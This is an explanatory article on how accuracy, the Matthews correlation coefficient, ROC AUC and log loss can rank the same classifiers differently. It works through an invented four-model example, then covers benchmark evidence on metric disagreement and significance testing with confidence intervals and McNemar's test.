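# When classification metrics disagree: how accuracy, MCC, log loss and ROC AUC can rank the same models differently

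## What the four metrics compute, and an example in which each picks a different model

A binary classifier is a model that sorts cases into two classes, such as tumours into malignant and benign, or emails into spam and non-spam. To find out how good one is, people run it on a test set, a collection of cases whose true class they know and on which the model did not train, and summarise the results in a number called a metric. Dozens of metrics exist. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) maps 22 from just one family, those computed only from the counts of right and wrong labels.

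Results tables often list accuracy, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC AUC) and log loss together. These metrics can rank different models first, even when they are computed from the same predictions. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues, 2026) treats such disagreement as expected, because each formula has a different mathematical emphasis. Much of the difference comes from what each formula takes as input, which depends on what a classifier outputs.

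### Scores, thresholds and the confusion matrix

One of the two classes is called "positive" and the other "negative", and which is which is a matter of convention. In biomedical work, the positives are usually the sick patients and the negatives the healthy ones (Chicco and Jurman, 2020, *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*).

Most classifiers give each case a score before assigning it a class. The score is higher for cases more likely to be positive. Some scores have no fixed scale and can only be used to rank cases. The scores in the worked example are probabilities between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.7 means a predicted 70% chance that the case is positive.

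A threshold turns a classifier's score into a decision. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, illustrates the difference by distinguishing predicting the chance of rain tomorrow from deciding whether to take an umbrella. The classifier labels a case "positive", or flags it, if its score reaches the threshold, and labels it "negative" otherwise. (scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* uses "greater than 0.5" instead of "at least 0.5", but the two rules differ only for a score of exactly 0.5, which no case in this section's example has.) The usual threshold is 0.5, but the same guide suggests a much lower one for a tumour detector, because missing a cancer is worse than doing an unnecessary further test.

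Once every case has a label, each falls into one of four groups:

- true positives (TP), positives that the classifier flagged;
- false negatives (FN), positives that it missed;
- false positives (FP), negatives that it flagged, also known as false alarms;
- true negatives (TN), negatives that it left alone.

The confusion matrix is the table of these four counts at one threshold. Changing the threshold can move cases from one group to another even though their scores stay the same, so a classifier has one confusion matrix for each way a threshold can split its scores.

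The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of cases that are truly positive, (TP + FN) divided by the total. It depends only on the test set, so it is the same for every model tested on that set. A base rate far from one half is called class imbalance. The true positive rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of positives that the classifier flags, TP / (TP + FN). The false positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags, FP / (FP + TN).

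### Four models and 1,000 cases

Suppose that four models, A, B, C and D, score the same 1,000 test cases, of which 100 are positive and 900 negative, so the base rate is 0.1. The models and cases are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, each model uses only two or three distinct scores, where a real classifier might produce hundreds.

| Model | Score | Positives with this score | Negatives with this score | Label at threshold 0.5 |
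|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 20 | 2 | positive |
| A | 0.01 | 80 | 898 | negative |
| B | 0.99 | 60 | 50 | positive |
| B | 0.01 | 40 | 850 | negative |
| C | 0.95 | 50 | 30 | positive |
| C | 0.6 | 40 | 170 | positive |
| C | 0.2 | 10 | 700 | negative |
| D | 0.7 | 28 | 12 | positive |
| D | 0.2 | 42 | 168 | negative |
| D | 0.04 | 30 | 720 | negative |

In the first row, Model A gave a score of 0.99 to 22 cases, of which 20 were positive and 2 negative. This table is enough to compute all four metrics.

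Adding up the rows on each side of the threshold gives each model's confusion matrix. Model C has two rows above 0.5, so it has 50 + 40 = 90 true positives and 30 + 170 = 200 false positives.

| Model | TP | FP | FN | TN | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | 80 | 898 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 40 | 850 | 0.60 | 0.056 |
| C | 90 | 200 | 10 | 700 | 0.90 | 0.222 |
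| D | 28 | 12 | 72 | 888 | 0.28 | 0.013 |

Model A flags 22 of the 1,000 cases, and 20 of those are positive, but it misses the other 80 positives. Model C misses only 10 positives, but it flags 290 cases, and 200 of those are false alarms.

### Which part of the output each metric uses

In *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues sort metrics by their input. Threshold measures use only the labels, ranking measures use the order of the scores, and probability measures treat the scores as probabilities and compare them with the actual outcomes. In *LxCIM*, Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025) use the same three groups but call them categorical, rank-based and probabilistic.

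| Metric | Input | Range | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | labels at one threshold | 0 to 1 | higher |
| MCC | labels at one threshold | −1 to 1 | higher |
| ROC AUC | order of the scores | 0 to 1 | higher |
| Log loss | the probabilities themselves | 0 to infinity | lower |

Predicted probabilities can be sorted to get a ranking, or thresholded to get labels, but you can't recover the ranking from the labels or the probabilities from the ranking. A published confusion matrix is therefore enough to recompute accuracy and MCC, while ROC AUC and log loss require the file of scores. If a model's scores have no fixed scale, you can compute its ROC AUC, but not its log loss until someone converts the scores into probabilities.

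Converting scores to labels can discard a lot of information. Brogueira and Figueiredo point out that a purely categorical metric doesn't distinguish between a wrong label with a score of 0.51 and one with a score of 0.90.

### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier labels correctly:

Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

Model A has the highest accuracy, at (20 + 898) / 1,000 = 0.918. Accuracy is (60 + 850) / 1,000 = 0.910 for B, (90 + 700) / 1,000 = 0.790 for C and (28 + 888) / 1,000 = 0.916 for D.

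Accuracy depends only on the number of correct labels. True positives and true negatives are interchangeable, and so are false positives and false negatives. Model D has 8 more true positives than model A, but A has 10 more true negatives, so A has two more correct labels out of 1,000. Brogueira and Figueiredo prove that a categorical metric with this kind of interchangeability can only be a function of the numbers of correct and incorrect labels. On a test set of fixed size, it therefore carries the same information as accuracy.

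### The Matthews correlation coefficient

MCC also starts from the labels, but combines the four counts differently:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The biochemist Brian Matthews introduced MCC in 1975, and Baldi and colleagues proposed it again in 2000 as a standard metric for machine learning. MCC is the Pearson correlation between the true labels and the predicted labels, with each label written as 1 or 0. It equals 1 when every label is right and −1 when every label is wrong, and its expected value is 0 for a classifier that tosses a coin. Swapping the positive and negative classes leaves it unchanged.

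A little algebra turns the numerator into something easier to picture. Let n be the number of cases, P the number of positives and F the number of cases that the classifier flags. If the flags had nothing to do with the truth, about P × F / n of the flagged cases would be positive by luck. The surplus of true positives over that number is TP − P × F / n. Multiply it by n, write out P, F and n in terms of the four counts, and what remains is exactly TP × TN − FP × FN. MCC is therefore this surplus, divided by a quantity that depends only on how many cases are positive and how many the classifier flags:

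MCC = (TP − P × F / n) / (√[F × (n − F) × P × (n − P)] / n)

The base rate is 0.1, so if Model B flagged its 110 cases at random, it would get 11 true positives on average. It gets 60, which is 49 more. The divisor is √(110 × 890 × 100 × 900) / 1,000 = 93.87, so the MCC is 49 / 93.87 = 0.522.

| Model | Flagged | True positives expected by luck | True positives | Surplus | Divisor | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
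| A | 22 | 2.2 | 20 | 17.8 | 44.005 | 0.404 |
| B | 110 | 11 | 60 | 49 | 93.87 | 0.522 |
| C | 290 | 29 | 90 | 61 | 136.13 | 0.448 |
| D | 40 | 4 | 28 | 24 | 58.79 | 0.408 |

Model B has the highest MCC. C has a larger surplus than B, but it flags so many more cases that its divisor exceeds B's by a greater proportion. Model A, which had the highest accuracy, has the lowest MCC, although both metrics are computed from the same four counts.

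### ROC AUC

Accuracy and MCC describe a classifier at one threshold, while the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve covers all thresholds. It plots the true positive rate (vertical) against the false positive rate (horizontal) as the threshold is lowered. When the threshold is above every score, the classifier flags nothing and both rates are 0. Each time the threshold passes a score, the classifier also flags the cases with that score and one or both rates rise, until it flags everything and both rates are 1. The name comes from the Second World War, when engineers used such curves to study radar receivers.

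ROC AUC is the area under the ROC curve. A ranking that puts every positive above every negative has an area of 1, and scores unrelated to the true labels have an expected area of 0.5.

There is a second definition, which gives the same number and is easier to compute by hand. Draw one positive and one negative at random. ROC AUC is the probability that the positive has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

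ROC AUC = (pairs in which the positive scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (number of positives × number of negatives)

The example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one positive and one negative. In Model C, the 50 positives at 0.95 score higher than the 870 negatives at 0.6 and 0.2, which gives 43,500 pairs. The 40 positives at 0.6 score higher than the 700 negatives at 0.2, which gives another 28,000. There are also 15,300 tied pairs (50 × 30 at 0.95, 40 × 170 at 0.6 and 10 × 700 at 0.2), and each counts as half, which adds 7,650. The ROC AUC is therefore 79,150 / 90,000 = 0.879.

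| Model | Positive scores higher | Tied | First column plus half the ties | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17,960 | 71,880 | 53,900 | 0.599 |
| B | 51,000 | 37,000 | 69,500 | 0.772 |
| C | 71,500 | 15,300 | 79,150 | 0.879 |
| D | 55,104 | 28,992 | 69,600 | 0.773 |

The area under model C's ROC curve is also 0.879. The curve runs in straight lines from (0, 0) to (0.033, 0.5) when the threshold passes 0.95, to (0.222, 0.9) when it passes 0.6, and then to (1, 1). The three strips under these lines have areas of about 0.008, 0.132 and 0.739. The lines slope because tied positives and negatives cross the threshold together.

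Model C wins clearly here. B and D are almost level, 100 pairs apart out of 90,000.

ROC AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If Model C output 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 instead of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.2, its ROC AUC would still be 0.879, although it would no longer flag any cases at a threshold of 0.5. ROC AUC also needs the whole test set at once because it compares pairs of cases, whereas a single case can be labelled right or wrong and, as the next formula shows, has its own log loss.

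### Log loss

Log loss, which also goes by the names cross-entropy loss and logistic loss, is the only one of the four that takes the probabilities at face value. For each case, look up the probability that the model gave to what in fact happened. For a positive this is the score p, and for a negative it is 1 − p. Take minus the natural logarithm of that probability, and average over all cases:

Log loss = −(1/n) × Σ [y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

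Here y is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, so that only one of the two terms survives for each case. Lower is better. The scale for a single case looks like this:

| Probability the model gave to what happened | Contribution of the case |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 |
| 0.8 | 0.223 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.2 | 1.609 |
| 0.05 | 2.996 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 |
| 0 | infinite |

The last row matters because a single infinite log loss makes the average infinite, whatever the model does on the other cases. Baygin and colleagues list log loss as infinite whenever a model predicts a probability of exactly 0 or 1 and is wrong.

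Model A gives every case a score of 0.99 or 0.01. It therefore gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.99 in the 918 cases it labels correctly and 0.01 in the 82 it gets wrong. The log losses sum to 918 × 0.01005 + 82 × 4.60517, or about 386.9, and the average over 1,000 cases is 0.387. Model B uses the same two scores but gets 910 cases right and 90 wrong, so its losses sum to 910 × 0.01005 + 90 × 4.60517, or about 423.6, and average 0.424.

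Model D takes six terms, one for the positives and one for the negatives at each score:

| Score | Contribution of the positives | Contribution of the negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 28 × 0.357 = 10.0 | 12 × 1.204 = 14.4 |
| 0.2 | 42 × 1.609 = 67.6 | 168 × 0.223 = 37.5 |
| 0.04 | 30 × 3.219 = 96.6 | 720 × 0.041 = 29.4 |

They add up to 255.5, for a log loss of 0.255. The same procedure gives 0.441 for Model C, and most of its total comes from the negatives. The 170 negatives with a score of 0.6 add about 156, and the 700 with a score of 0.2 add about another 156. Model D has the lowest log loss by a wide margin.

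With more than two classes, accuracy is still the share of correct labels, and log loss is still the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true class. MCC has a general formula for larger confusion matrices, and its maximum is 1 but its minimum is somewhere between −1 and 0. ROC AUC becomes an average of two-class areas. The scikit-learn page *Metrics and scoring* describes averaging over all pairs of classes or over each class against the rest.

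### The results table, with a baseline

Put together, the results are these:

| Model | Accuracy | MCC | ROC AUC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.918 | 0.404 | 0.599 | 0.387 |
| B | 0.910 | 0.522 | 0.772 | 0.424 |
| C | 0.790 | 0.448 | 0.879 | 0.441 |
| D | 0.916 | 0.408 | 0.773 | 0.255 |
| Baseline (0.1 for every case) | 0.900 | 0 (by convention) | 0.500 | 0.325 |
| Best model | A | B | C | D |

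Each metric ranks a different model first. A makes the fewest errors (accuracy), B's predicted labels correlate best with the true labels (MCC), C puts the cases in the best order (ROC AUC), and D's probabilities fit the outcomes best (log loss). Each model also ranks third or last of the four on at least one other metric. A is last on MCC and ROC AUC, C is last on accuracy and log loss, B is third on every metric except MCC, and D is third on MCC.

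The baseline row shows a model that has learned only the base rate and gives every case a score of 0.1. A results table without such a row is hard to interpret, because an uninformative model gets a different value on each of the four metrics, and a number that looks good may be no better than that value.

At a threshold of 0.5, the baseline flags nobody. It is right about the 900 negatives and wrong about the 100 positives, so its accuracy is 0.900, the share of the larger class. All 90,000 pairs are ties, so its ROC AUC is 0.5. Its log loss is 0.1 × 2.303 + 0.9 × 0.105 = 0.325. No other constant score gives a lower log loss on these cases. For example, 0.05 for everyone gives 0.346, and 0.2 gives 0.362.

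MCC is undefined for the baseline. With no flagged cases, TP and FP are both 0, so the numerator is 0 × 900 − 0 × 100 = 0, and the denominator is also 0 because it contains the factor TP + FP. Chicco and Jurman assign a value by replacing the empty cells of the confusion matrix with a small number ε and taking the limit as ε shrinks to 0. For the baseline, this gives an MCC of about 0.059 at ε = 1 and 0.006 at ε = 0.01, falling towards 0 in proportion to the square root of ε. Coin tossing also has an expected MCC of 0, so this convention scores a classifier that never flags anything the same as one that flags at random, which seems reasonable. Not all software follows it, however. Baygin and colleagues found that scikit-learn 1.9.1 reports 0 for such a classifier, whereas their own implementation of the formula leaves the value undefined. A reported MCC of 0 may therefore mean either that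 the model's labels had no correlation with the truth or that the model flagged no cases.

Model C has lower accuracy than this baseline, 0.790 compared with 0.900. Models A, B and C all have worse log loss than the baseline, so by that metric it would be better to quote the base rate for every case than to use any of their probabilities. This is true even though B and C have the two highest values of MCC and C also has the highest ROC AUC. Only D beats the baseline on all four metrics.

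It would be rash to choose D on that ground alone. At the threshold of 0.5, D finds 28 of the 100 positives, while B finds 60 and C finds 90, and whether that matters depends on how serious a missed positive is. Before weighing that, it helps to check four possible causes of the disagreement. The first is chance, because a gap that would vanish on a fresh test set needs no further explanation. A's lead over D on accuracy, for instance, rests on two cases in 1,000. The other causes are class balance combined with the threshold, overconfident probabilities (closer to 0 or 1 than the observed frequencies justify), and ROC curves that cross.

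## How often the choice of metric changes the ranking

The worked example is contrived so that each of the four metrics gives a different winner. The metrics usually disagree less on real models, but switching metrics still often changes the winner. In a November 2026 comparison of 23 models, switching from ROC AUC to log loss changed the best model on 28 of 48 datasets. Other pairs of metrics agree much more closely.

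### Measuring the agreement between two rankings

Counting changes of winner ignores everything below first place. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, uses the whole ranking. Rank the models under each metric, take the difference d between each model's two ranks, and compute

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (k × (k² − 1))

where k is the number of models and no two models tie. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Unrelated orders give 0 on average. For ROC AUC and log loss in the worked example:

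| Model | Rank on ROC AUC | Rank on log loss | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The squares add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/60 = −0.4. The same calculation gives −0.8 for accuracy and MCC, and +0.8 for accuracy and log loss. These figures are coarse because there are only four models: swapping two adjacent models in otherwise identical rankings lowers ρ from 1 to 0.8.

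Kendall's τ is a second measure and is easier to interpret. It is the share of model pairs that two metrics rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. In the example, ROC AUC and log loss rank two of the six pairs in the same order and four in opposite orders, so τ = −1/3. If there are no ties, the share of pairs ranked in opposite orders is (1 − τ) / 2.

### Twenty-three models on 48 biomedical datasets

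Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues (2026), in *TabBioMed*, tested models on 94 public biomedical datasets, including health records, gene measurements and properties of candidate drugs. On the 48 datasets with two classes, they ranked up to 23 models by ROC AUC and then by four other metrics. One was log loss. The other three were:

- PR AUC, the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly positive) against the true positive rate;
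- the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 or 0;
- expected calibration error (ECE), which groups cases by predicted probability and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the observed share of positives in each group, weighted by group size.

Higher is better for PR AUC, and lower is better for the other two. The table compares each metric's ranking with the ranking by ROC AUC. The medians are taken across datasets, and the share of reversed pairs is calculated from τ.

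| Agreement with ROC AUC | PR AUC | Log loss | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Spearman ρ | 0.926 | 0.608 | 0.674 | 0.130 |
| Median Kendall τ | 0.800 | 0.452 | 0.520 | 0.083 |
| Pairs of models reversed | 10% | 27% | 24% | 46% |
| Datasets with a different top model | 19 of 48 | 28 of 48 | 26 of 48 | 44 of 48 |

On a typical dataset, then, log loss reverses ROC AUC's order for about a quarter of model pairs. The winner changes more often than that figure might suggest. PR AUC and ROC AUC have different winners on 40% of the datasets, even though the correlation between their rankings is above 0.9. A high correlation can come largely from agreement about the weak models. A single decision tree, for example, has the worst average rank on every metric in the table except ECE. The top models are close together, so a small change in their order is enough to change the winner.

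The ranking by ECE is almost unrelated to the ranking by ROC AUC. The top model differs on 92% of datasets, compared with about 96% if the two orders were random. Some disagreement is expected, because ECE doesn't measure whether a model can tell positives from negatives. The baseline in the worked example has an ECE of 0 because its constant score equals the base rate, but its ROC AUC is only 0.5. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues therefore use ECE only as a supplementary diagnostic and judge the probabilities by log loss and the Brier score.

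Agreement was lower on imbalanced data. The team split the datasets at an imbalance ratio of 2, where one class is twice as large as the other. The worked example, with a ratio of 9, would fall in the imbalanced group.

| Agreement with ROC AUC | 25 more balanced datasets | 23 imbalanced datasets |
|---|---|---|
| PR AUC, median ρ | 0.949 | 0.917 |
| Log loss, median ρ | 0.705 | 0.489 |
| Brier score, median ρ | 0.774 | 0.498 |
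| Log loss, different top model | 13 (52%) | 15 (65%) |

The drop in correlation for log loss and the Brier score is large. The increase in changed winners under log loss is less convincing, since it would disappear if three datasets had gone the other way. Some of the drop in correlation may be noise, because an imbalanced test set has fewer cases of the rarer class than a balanced one of the same size, which makes each model's ROC AUC less certain.

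### The models that move most

Averaging each model's rank over the datasets shows which kinds of model gain or lose from a change of metric. Lower ranks are better.

| Model | Mean rank on ROC AUC | Mean rank on log loss | Mean rank on ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealTabPFNv2.5 | 6.30 | 8.91 | 12.02 |
| TabICLv2 | 7.76 | 6.83 | 9.73 |
| Ridge model | 11.33 | 14.35 | 12.67 |
| Support vector machine (SVM) | 12.31 | 7.79 | 8.54 |
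| NeoLsSVM | 17.10 | 14.52 | 5.94 |

RealTabPFNv2.5 and TabICLv2 are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables before being applied to a new one. RealTabPFNv2.5 leads on ROC AUC, and TabICLv2 leads on log loss. Their averages cover slightly different sets of datasets, because RealTabPFNv2.5 has results for only 46 of the 48.

The SVM gains the most when the metric changes from ROC AUC to log loss, rising from 15th of 23 to second. This may be because an SVM's raw scores are not probabilities, so software commonly converts them by fitting a curve to observed outcomes. That step can correct badly scaled scores that other models would output unchanged. The benchmark did not test this explanation. The ridge model, a linear model, falls the most, from 12th to 17th.

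For two-class problems, Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues chose each tuned model's settings by its ROC AUC on validation data, trying up to 100 configurations besides the default. ROC AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so this procedure did not penalise bad probabilities. Tuning for log loss might have led to different settings and a different ranking. The 28 changes of winner therefore describe what happens when models are tuned for one metric and reported on another. They may overstate or understate the disagreement between models tuned for each metric separately.

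### Which metrics papers report

The benchmark's metric comparison also omits accuracy and MCC. The omission of accuracy matters because many papers rely on it. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences for *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, which argues for wider use of the Brier score and log loss. Among the papers with binary classifiers, accuracy was reported by 55.8% at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and 61.3% at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. At CHIL, a conference on machine learning for health, 78.8% reported ROC AUC and 33.6% reported accuracy.

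Fewer than 15% of the papers used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used log loss, even though developers routinely train models by minimising it. The percentages are approximate. A check with a stronger language model confirmed the overall pattern, but the researchers checked only a handful of papers by hand. The survey has no figure for MCC, which was not on its list of metrics.

These papers seldom report both ROC AUC and log loss, so readers could miss disagreements between the two metrics even if they were as frequent as those in the biomedical benchmark.

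### Accuracy compared with the other metrics

The broadest evidence here on accuracy is much older. In *An experimental comparison of performance measures for classification*, Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Modroiu (2009) ran six learning algorithms, including decision trees, naive Bayes and logistic regression, on 30 small and medium-sized datasets, half with two classes and half with more. They repeated five-fold cross-validation 20 times, each time dividing the data into five parts and testing on each part a model trained on the other four. This gave 600 results per dataset, and they computed 18 measures for each. They calculated the rank correlations between the measures within each dataset and averaged them over the 30 datasets.

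| Rank correlation | Kappa | ROC AUC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Kappa | | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| ROC AUC | | | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Brier score | | | | 0.63 |

The ROC AUC figures are for one of four multiclass versions in the study, and the other three differ by at most 0.02. Log loss has the weakest agreement with the other metrics. Ferri and colleagues attribute its low correlations mostly to its lack of an upper limit.

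MCC was not among the 18 measures, but Cohen's kappa is a reasonable stand-in. Kappa is accuracy minus the accuracy expected by chance, divided by one minus that expected accuracy. In terms of the four counts, its numerator is a constant multiple of MCC's. In the worked example, kappa ranks the models in the same order as MCC, with 0.521 for Model B, 0.367 for C, 0.364 for D and 0.303 for A.

The correlation of 0.98 between accuracy and kappa is limited evidence that accuracy and MCC hardly ever disagree, because only one of the 15 two-class datasets had a smaller class below 20% of the cases. When the two classes are exactly equal in size, kappa is 2 × accuracy − 1, so kappa and accuracy rank models identically. Ferri and colleagues found practically no difference between the two measures on balanced datasets and a larger difference on imbalanced ones.

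All these correlations are probably higher than they would be for rankings of models alone. Each one pools the results of six algorithms on 100 test folds, and an easy fold improves every metric for every algorithm, which makes the metrics agree regardless of which algorithm is better. The correlation of 0.67 between ROC AUC and log loss is still close to the 0.608 in the biomedical benchmark.

The recent evidence on accuracy and MCC is more limited, and some of it concerns the metrics' values instead of how they rank models. Liu and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.903, a ROC AUC of 0.916 and an MCC of 0.446 for one model on a bank marketing dataset. The metrics have different scales, so their values can differ this much even when all three rank that model above a second one.

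The same distinction matters in *Evaluating MCC for Low-Frequency Cyberattack Detection in Imbalanced Intrusion Detection Data* (Thiyagarajan and Williams, 2025). One of its datasets has 36 attacks among 20,036 records. Several classifiers detected none of the attacks, which gives an accuracy of about 99.82% and an MCC of 0. Another detected all 36, with an accuracy of 99.995% and an MCC of 0.986. MCC makes the difference much easier to see, but both metrics rank this classifier above those that detected nothing. Thiyagarajan and Williams write that its accuracy was slightly lower than that of weaker models. This cannot be right, because an accuracy of 99.995% means a single error, and only a perfect classifier could have done better.

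The web attack dataset has a base rate of 9.8%, almost the same as in the worked example, but many classifiers tested on it had accuracy above 99% and MCC between 0.97 and 0.99. The base rate alone evidently doesn't determine how far the two metrics diverge. These classifiers made so few errors that both metrics were near their maximum, whereas the four models in the worked example make between 82 and 210 errors each.

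Chicco and Jurman do report a change of winner among five classifiers for predicting colon cancer. The k-nearest neighbours method, which labels a case according to the most similar training cases, had the highest accuracy, 0.80, but came third on MCC, at 0.48. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, had the highest MCC, 0.55, with an accuracy of 0.78. The top three all changed rank, while fourth and fifth stayed the same, so ρ between the two rankings is 0.7.

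In virus classification, by contrast, *CANN* (2026) reports almost perfect agreement among accuracy and four other metrics. The same two of seven methods came first and second under every metric on all four datasets. But two of the five metrics, balanced accuracy and macro-recall, always produced identical rankings. All five also use only the predicted labels, so the comparison can't reveal the disagreements with ROC AUC or log loss that are common elsewhere.

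### Close models change places more easily

Two metrics are more likely to rank a pair of models in opposite orders when the gap between the models is small. *Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance* (2020) measured this for MCC and the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate. It divided pairs of classifiers into thirds by the difference in their F1 scores. The odds that the classifier with the lower F1 score had the higher MCC were 4.36 times as high in the third with the smallest differences as in the third with the largest.

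Across all 94 datasets in the biomedical benchmark, Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two of the ten models with the best average ranks. Some of the 28 new winners under log loss may therefore have performed about as well as the models they replaced.

A change of winner may also make little difference to performance. Canay (2026), in *SoftMCC*, used seven metrics to choose from the same candidate models on 18 imbalanced classification tasks, then compared the chosen models by their MCC on test data. Canay's own metric showed no general advantage over the six established ones, which included ROC AUC, PR AUC and the Brier score. Only one of the six comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The comparison used only MCC, so it doesn't show how much worse the chosen models might have been on log loss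 or ROC AUC.

Models can also change rank under a single metric when the data are split differently. Even for the most stable metric in Canay's study, the average correlation between the rankings from two splits works out at about 0.63.

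## Checking that the difference is larger than chance

A test set is a sample. Another 1,000 cases from the same source would give every model slightly different metric values, which can change the order of two models that are close. Metrics respond to different cases, so a few cases included by chance can change which model ranks first on one metric but not on another. Two metrics can therefore disagree just because the test set is small.

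Models A and D in the worked example come close to this. Suppose that the 22 cases A flags all lie among D's 40. The models then differ only on the 18 cases that D flags and A does not, of which 8 are positive and 10 negative. The table below varies that split and keeps everything else fixed, so A's accuracy stays at 0.918 and its MCC at 0.404.

| Positives among the 18 | D's accuracy | D's MCC | Winner on accuracy | Winner on MCC |
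|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.914 | 0.391 | A | A |
| 8 (the example) | 0.916 | 0.408 | A | D |
| 9 | 0.918 | 0.425 | tie | D |
| 10 | 0.920 | 0.442 | D | D |

Accuracy and MCC rank different models first only if exactly 8 of the 18 cases are positive. Both rank A first if 7 are positive and D first if 10 are.

### How far each metric can move by chance

The usual measure of this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. If many test sets came from the same source, about 95% of the intervals computed from them would contain the model's true value, which is its value on unlimited cases from that source. The interval is roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For accuracy, the standard error is √[accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n], and for log loss it is the standard deviation of the individual losses divided by √n. MCC needs a longer approximation, which *Asymptotic Properties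 of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (Itaya, Tamura and colleagues, 2024) derives from the four cells of the confusion matrix.

| Model | Accuracy | MCC | ROC AUC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.918 ± 0.017 | 0.404 ± 0.095 | 0.599 ± 0.039 | 0.387 ± 0.078 |
| B | 0.910 ± 0.018 | 0.522 ± 0.086 | 0.772 ± 0.049 | 0.424 ± 0.082 |
| C | 0.790 ± 0.025 | 0.448 ± 0.056 | 0.879 ± 0.035 | 0.441 ± 0.033 |
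| D | 0.916 ± 0.017 | 0.408 ± 0.102 | 0.773 ± 0.050 | 0.255 ± 0.038 |

The margins for MCC and ROC AUC are wide for a test set of 1,000 because both metrics depend mainly on the 100 positives. Changing a single case in Model B's results makes this visible:

| Change to one case in Model B | Accuracy | MCC | ROC AUC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missed positive moves from 0.01 to 0.99 | +0.001 | +0.0075 | +0.0050 | −0.0046 |
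| A false alarm moves from 0.99 to 0.01 | +0.001 | +0.0032 | +0.0006 | −0.0046 |

Each positive is in 900 of the pairs that make up ROC AUC and each negative is in 100, so a positive counts nine times as much. The positives contribute about 98% of the sampling variance (the squared standard error) of B's ROC AUC and about 75% of the variance of its MCC. Nearly all the rest of the MCC variance comes from the 50 false alarms, and the 850 true negatives add about 0.1%.

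Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen (2025), in *powerROC*, a tool for planning test-set sizes, use a variance formula for ROC AUC that leads to the same conclusion. With θ for the ROC AUC and P for the number of positives among n cases, it simplifies in large samples to

Variance ≈ ½ × θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − θ)/(2 − θ) + θ/(1 + θ)] × [1/P + 1/(n − P)]

In the example, the last bracket is 1/100 + 1/900, and most of it comes from the 100 positives. Adding another 900 negatives would shrink the standard error by only 2.5%, while adding 100 positives would shrink it by 26%. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 100 cases of each class, which the example just meets. That is enough to estimate B's ROC AUC to within about 0.05, but comparing two close models requires far more precision. Grolleau and colleagues also warn that such rules can leave a study too small.

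### A paired test for accuracy

The margins above describe one model at a time. They are a poor guide to small differences between two models because both are tested on the same cases, and a hard test set usually lowers both results. For example, Model A has an accuracy of 0.918 ± 0.017 and the baseline that flags nobody has 0.900 ± 0.019, so the intervals overlap. But the two differ only on the 22 cases that A flags, and A is right on 20 of them, which would be very unlikely if they were equally accurate.

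McNemar's test formalises this reasoning. It discards every case on which both models are right or both are wrong, and asks whether the remaining cases split more unevenly than fair coin tosses would. Between A and D, there are 18 such cases if A's flags lie inside D's. A is right on the 10 negatives and D on the 8 positives. The exact two-sided p-value is twice the probability of 8 or fewer heads in 18 tosses:

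p = 2 × [C(18, 0) + C(18, 1) + … + C(18, 8)] / 2¹⁸ ≈ 0.81

C(18, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 18. Two equally accurate models would produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 8 about 81% of the time. For A against the baseline, the split of 20 to 2 gives p ≈ 0.0001.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found that the exact test's false positive rate stayed well below the nominal 5%, so some real differences go undetected. The paper recommends the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. The mid-p test's false positive rate never exceeded 5% in 9,595 scenarios. For A and D it gives p = 0.65, which leaves the conclusion unchanged. With 18 differing cases, either version would need a split of at least 14 to 4, an accuracy gap of 0.010, to reach p < 0.05.

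We can't tell from the two confusion matrices how many flagged cases A and D share, but here it hardly matters. If they shared none, they would differ on 62 cases, split 32 to 30, and p would rise to 0.90. A's lead of eight cases over B could also be due to chance, since even with the greatest possible overlap the split is 48 to 40 and p is about 0.46. A's accuracy lead is secure only against C, which it beats by 128 cases.

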